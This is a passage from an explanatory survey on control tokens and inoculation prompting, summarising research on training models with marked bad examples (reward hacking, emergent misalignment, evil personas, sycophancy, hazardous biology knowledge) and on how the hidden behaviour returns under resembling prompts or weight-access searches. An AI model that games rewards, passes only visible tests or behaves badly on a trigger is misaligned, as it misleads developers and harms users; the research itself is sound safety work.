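Llama 2 and Falcon date from 2023, and current models follow instructions much more closely. For a common attribute such as sentiment, a written instruction to a capable model is now the sensible first choice. It needs no labels or training, and the user can change it at any time. If the model follows it too weakly, modest guidance can strengthen its effect, but this requires a second prediction for every word.

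A control token is more useful when the attribute is easier to label than to describe. A developer may have thousands of replies scored by a reward model but no good explanation of why the best ones are better. Tokens also suit precise rates, such as how often See and colleagues' chatbot asked questions. An instruction to ask a question 30% of the time is hard to follow in a single reply because the model has no record of how often it has asked one in other conversations.

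Tokens can also be the better choice when a model must be small or cheap to run. In the comparative study, Llama 2 used 138 gigabytes of memory, while CTRL used 14. A developer who needs a small, fast model for one job may get better control from a few thousand tagged examples than from instructions that the model follows poorly. The token adds almost nothing to the cost of each reply, whereas a long instruction takes up space in every prompt.

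The main extra work in using control tokens during pretraining is labelling the text, because the model has to train on it anyway. Tagging is useful at this stage if the developer wants to keep text they would otherwise have to remove, such as abusive posts. Steering alone is a weaker reason to pretrain with tokens, since fine-tuning can add them later. In Castillo and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning with written prompts gave the strongest steering and also let users ask for concepts that had no token in training.

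## Tagging bad examples and leaving the token out in use

Most of the control tokens described so far are used to ask for good text, but inoculation uses a prompt or token to label bad text during training. A developer trains a model on unwanted behaviour under a prompt or token that names it, then leaves it out in use. The aim is for the model to connect the bad behaviour with that prompt or token and otherwise behave much as it did before the training.

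As with toxic text in pretraining, deleting the bad examples would often remove something worth learning. A set of programming answers may teach a useful style and also contain security flaws. In reinforcement learning, a model may earn a high reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes only the visible tests. This is called reward hacking, and developers can't always tell which answers involve it.

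### Learning capitals without learning Spanish

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example and left it out in testing, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in ordinary letters.

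Training can also include the instruction in only part of the data. When half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, ordinary training produced a model that used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly in general, for example by lying or giving dangerous medical advice. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant." in front of every example in three datasets that have this effect. When tested without the instruction, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the unmodified data. But they kept the narrow behaviour, so the model trained on insecure code still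 wrote insecure code.

### Why omitting the marker may work

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, which leaves the model less to learn. Suppose that before training, the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time and in capitals 1% of the time, and the instruction raises Spanish to 95%.

| Habit in the training answers | Probability without the instruction | Loss | Probability with the instruction | Loss |
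|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1% | 6.6 bits | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| Capitals | 1% | 6.6 bits | 1% | 6.6 bits |

For a choice between two options, training pushes the model towards the option in the data in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that option. The instruction cuts the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05 and leaves the push towards capitals unchanged.

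Training on examples of cheating can even reduce cheating. If an instruction makes the model cheat in 95% of its answers and only 60% of the training answers cheat, training under that instruction makes the model cheat less. A parallel project in Anthropic's Fellows programme used inoculation against reward hacking. In the online discussion of its post, *Inoculation prompting*, a project member wrote that the method seems to work by making the model behave worse than the training data. The original theory was that a model told to cheat remains obedient when it does so.

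Tan and colleagues found that the wording matters, which supports their explanation. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention them did not. In another test, they taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob." then suppressed Spanish about as well as the direct instruction. A similar prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

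But the explanation is incomplete. As with Gao and colleagues' models trained only on tagged text, the training doesn't determine what the model should write without the marker. The capitals in the Spanish experiment could also have appeared only with the instruction. Inoculation depends on the model keeping the good behavior and dropping the bad one when the marker is absent, although the data contain both only with the marker.

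Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that any fixed prompt would produce part of the effect. If every training example starts with the same sentence, the model may associate all the habits it learns, good and bad, with that sentence. They repeated and extended seven experiments from the literature. In one, irrelevant sentences partly or fully suppressed the habits in the data, and a fixed inoculation instruction suppressed the wanted habit along with the unwanted one. Using thousands of different wordings restored most of the wanted habit, but in most of their experiments it also brought back the unwanted one. But in their version of the Spanish experiment, irrelevant prompts suppressed nothing, and each result came from a single training run. Riché and Warncke conclude that the context effect is real but say they can't tell how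 large it is.

In a later comparison, the wording mattered more. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers written in an "evil" persona and had another model score how evil the results were from 0 to 100. Ordinary training gave a score of about 92, and training with instructions to be evil gave 32. Random sentences and neutral instructions hardly helped, leaving 97% and 95% of the evil behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that instructions asking for the bad behaviour work better than placebo prompts. In its models, strong instructions cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%.

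Grant and colleagues also found that most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. They confirmed that inoculation lowers the loss on evil text, as Tan and colleagues' explanation predicts. Inoculation also brought the training signal close to zero along an internal direction associated with evil. But it still protected the model when they removed that part of the signal entirely, so something else must contribute.

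In the same study, protection traded off against learning. A single fixed instruction protected the model almost completely but also kept it from learning a harmless habit, writing in capitals. Varying the instruction among three wordings raised the model's use of capitals to 55%, compared with 99% after ordinary training, but weakened the protection.

### Inoculation in the training of Claude

Anthropic uses the method in its own models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists inoculation prompting among the company's measures against reward hacking and says it was used in the "highest-risk settings". Anthropic was concerned that a model rewarded for cheating might become misaligned in other ways.

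A footnote mentions one such setting, maths problems whose prompt used inoculation. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model rate each reinforcement learning task from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power. These problems scored highest, though no task scored above 18. Reward hacking was not significantly more common in Opus 4.6 than in earlier models, except for a moderate increase in over-eager behaviour when it operated a computer's graphical interface. Because Anthropic used several measures at once, this result doesn't show how much inoculation contributed.

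*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used the method as a backup measure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### How the behaviour comes back

Trait leakage, in which the unwanted behaviour appears without its marker, may occur with no special prompt or only with prompts that resemble the marker. Ordinary safety tests can easily miss the second kind.

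In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculated models under many system prompts. One dataset had 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained in the ordinary way claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten inoculated models, seven did so in at most 1% of replies, and only one clearly failed. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, the other nine claimed to be Hitler nearly every time.

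The behaviour also returned under instructions that resembled the original or had the opposite meaning, though how often varied greatly between training runs. With a different inoculation instruction, it returned only when the wording was very similar. In models inoculated against the effects of insecure code, harmless instructions to be honest produced misaligned answers, so a user could trigger the behaviour by accident. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model.

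Training on the model's own output reduces leakage. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. Under that instruction, 21.6% of its replies to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the wrong answers used in training, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training on its own answers also stopped similar or opposite instructions from causing any misalignment. This fits the idea of surprise, since a model has little to learn from answers it would already have given under the same instruction. The approach did not help one of the other models tested. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. These results matter for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and often on its own reasoning.

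A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it will bring the behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared prompts by the internal activity they produce in the model just before it replies. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time under the training instruction, which explicitly asks for malice. Across many prompts, the rate of misaligned answers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with similarity to the internal activity seen in training, and a correlation of 0.67 with similarity in meaning, measured by a separate text model. For a model inoculated against capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. Measuring internal similarity could help developers find risky prompts before release, but these correlations don't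 prove that the similarity causes the behaviour.

### Adding a few clean examples

If every training example carries the marker, the model gets no examples of what to do without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore use a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. Their method, stratified inoculation, puts varied ordinary prompts on the clean examples and the inoculation instruction on the rest. The clean examples make up 5% of the data, but the method repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training run.

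This reduced trait leakage in all six combinations of model and behaviour, and on average preserved more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation instruction helped less, so the different prompts matter. Leakage was still higher than in models trained only on clean examples.

Leakage rose substantially when bad examples were mistakenly included in the clean set, but hardly at all when clean examples were mistakenly given the inoculation instruction. A developer should therefore choose the clean set strictly, as with the texts for a "good" token.

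Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones. Bad behaviour under that instruction fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, as conditional training predicts, but the instruction still brought back a substantial amount of it.

### Teaching a token its meaning first

When bad training examples are tagged with an English instruction, similar English prompts can bring the behaviour back later. A new symbol doesn't resemble other prompts, but it also has no meaning to the model, so it can't make the bad behaviour less surprising during training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) therefore teach the model what the token means in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

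They wrote about 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and behave well outside it. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text, then on normal conversations. Finally, they trained it on about 18,000 examples of risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. Some versions of the advice also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English, to test whether the model would still learn that style.

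| Model and system prompt in use | Misaligned answers to similar questions | Misaligned answers in other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Midtraining, prompt with a related English word | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.37 |

The method more than halved misalignment, and the harmless styles carried over to ordinary use. The same system prompts did not reduce misalignment without the midtraining, which suggests that not just any fixed prompt is enough. The content of the documents explains only part of the effect, because documents about harmless modes, including one in which the AI turns every conversation to baking, also lowered misalignment, by 9 points on similar questions and 13 points elsewhere. Documents about unsafe behaviour lowered it by an average of about 32 points on similar questions and 20 points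 elsewhere.

The last row of the table shows that the new token did not isolate the behaviour. Although the researchers left the token out, a related English word restored much of the misalignment, and on similar questions the worst case matched the model without midtraining. This is probably because the documents explain the token in ordinary words, which links it to those words.

The method did not work consistently on the model with 30 billion parameters. On the one with 550 billion, it reduced misalignment in other tests but not noticeably on similar questions. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their settings only for the middle model size. Using more documents did not reliably help. In a separate set of runs, misalignment was lowest, at 0.26 and 0.19, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 0.38 and 0.26 with 1.8 billion.

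Plain inoculation instructions did better than the token on questions about risky advice and about equally well on other tests, and they preserved some of the styles better. The token did better in one reinforcement learning experiment, which rewarded only dangerous advice. The best version of the token method kept misalignment near zero in every training run, while plain instructions failed in at least one. When the reward also required following formatting instructions, plain instructions did better again.

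### Removing the token before release

Africa and Holmes give the token its meaning in a different way, and then take it away:

1. They add a new token to a finished model and train only the vectors that represent it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training uses about a thousand pairs of answers to the same request, one with the bad behaviour and one without it, and questions such as which of the two shows more of what the token names.
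2. They fine-tune the model with the token as the whole system prompt for every bad example. As in stratified inoculation, clean examples with ordinary prompts make up the rest, here half of the data.
3. They delete the token's vectors before release. Anything a user types then turns into other tokens.

They tested this on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, using harmful advice and unpopular tastes in art. After stratified inoculation with an English instruction, typing that instruction made 12% to 32% of the answers misaligned. After inoculation with the token, typing the same instruction made at most 8% misaligned. For sports advice on one model, inoculating with the token instead of the instruction lowered the rate from 32% to 0.1%.

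This comparison favours the token, because the typed instruction had been the marker for only one of the two sets of models. A new token with no trained meaning also lowered the average for sports and finance from 17.9% to 2.0%, close to the trained token's 1.8%. The trained meaning helped when the researchers tried other text. They could imitate an untrained token with ordinary typed characters, but in sports and finance, none of 21 typed prompts made the models with the trained token noticeably more dangerous than the original model. Some prompts still worked on medical advice and artistic tastes. An automated search with access to the model's weights also recovered part of the behaviour in two of the three models.

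Deleting the token does not reduce leakage that occurs without a marker. With ordinary prompts, the three models leaked about as much as they did after stratified inoculation. One of them also showed less of the wanted behaviour, giving historical background in 15% to 49% of its answers, compared with about 50% under the English instruction.

The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. In the sycophancy test, researchers trained models on conversations in which an assistant affirmed the user's proposed answer to a maths problem, then measured how often the models affirmed wrong answers. Without any marker, one model affirmed wrong answers 27.4% of the time, hardly less than the 29.8% without inoculation and well above the 17.7% with an English instruction. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points to a more general difficulty. Besides not agreeing, the model has to reject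 the false claim and give the right answer, and inoculation rarely achieves this.

In the harassment test, the English instruction asked for a mean reply. Two of the three original models already obeyed it, so there was no hidden behaviour to protect. Inoculating with that instruction made the models less likely to obey it, while inoculating with the token reduced their obedience much less. When given the English instruction, the models inoculated with the token scored 41 to 54 out of 100 for harassment, compared with 25 to 26 for those inoculated with the instruction.

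### Marking dangerous knowledge

Inoculation can also apply to facts. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a token before hazardous sentences in a collection of biology texts and continued pretraining a model on the texts. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions and on hazardous ones, which it learned to refuse without the token and answer with it. The provider runs the model without the token.

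Unlike plain inoculation, this method trains the model directly on what to do without the marker. It also differs from the "good" and "bad" tokens of Korbak and colleagues, since users need no token to get safe behaviour. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice tests:

| Training | Hazardous questions answered correctly, % | Harmless questions answered correctly, % |
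|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Refusals only | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| Unlearning | 22.9 | 72.7 |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |

Unlearning here means changing the model's weights to remove the knowledge. Training on refusals alone blocked the most hazardous answers, but the model also refused many harmless questions. Token inoculation gave the best balance in all five models tested, although the models still answered up to 30% of the hazardous questions correctly.

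When the model had to write its own answers, it refused 88% of the hazardous questions and 30% of harmless ones on a closely related subject. With training on refusals alone, these figures were 95% and 48%. Refusing almost a third of harmless questions is still a serious problem.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answers it withholds. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the training data tagged with the token from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This is an argument for keeping dangerous knowledge in a model, but only if users can't obtain the weights and the provider controls which tokens reach the model.

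### Hiding a behaviour or removing it

In all these methods, inoculation mostly hides the behaviour. When Africa and Holmes restored the deleted token, the behaviour came back. Inoculation also does little to reduce a habit the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an evil model on evil answers, their three-instruction version reduced its score by only 0.7 points compared with ordinary training. Adding a vector for evil to the model's internal activity during training, then leaving it out in use, reduced the score by 61 points.

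Hiding a bad behaviour behind a token has advantages over removing it when the behaviour is hard to separate from something useful. Africa and Holmes compared their method with GRAFT, which directs what the model learns from bad examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. GRAFT leaked less of the bad behaviour in 11 of 12 comparisons on the main tasks. However, on sports advice, one model kept its habit of giving historical background in only 13% of answers after GRAFT, compared with 89% after inoculation with the token. Another model kept more of the habit with GRAFT, so removal doesn't always lose more useful behaviour.

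Removal can also be incomplete. In Lee and colleagues' test with written answers, a model that had undergone unlearning refused almost no hazardous questions and answered most of them incorrectly. AI judges still found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its responses, compared with 6.9% for a model with token inoculation.

How much a hidden behaviour matters depends on what the original model would do if asked. If it already writes rude replies on request, a hidden ability to be rude gives users little that they didn't have. The greater risk is then that an innocent prompt brings out the behaviour, and clean examples under varied prompts are a reasonable defence. Developers should also test models under prompts that resemble their training, whether the models were inoculated or trained on a mixture of good and bad data without inoculation. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o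 trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled the training format.

A model's hidden ability to use dangerous knowledge is a serious problem if anyone can download the model. Deleting the token doesn't solve this, because someone with the weights can search for a substitute or retrain the model. For such models, it is better to filter the knowledge out before pretraining, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, even if the filter also removes some harmless knowledge.
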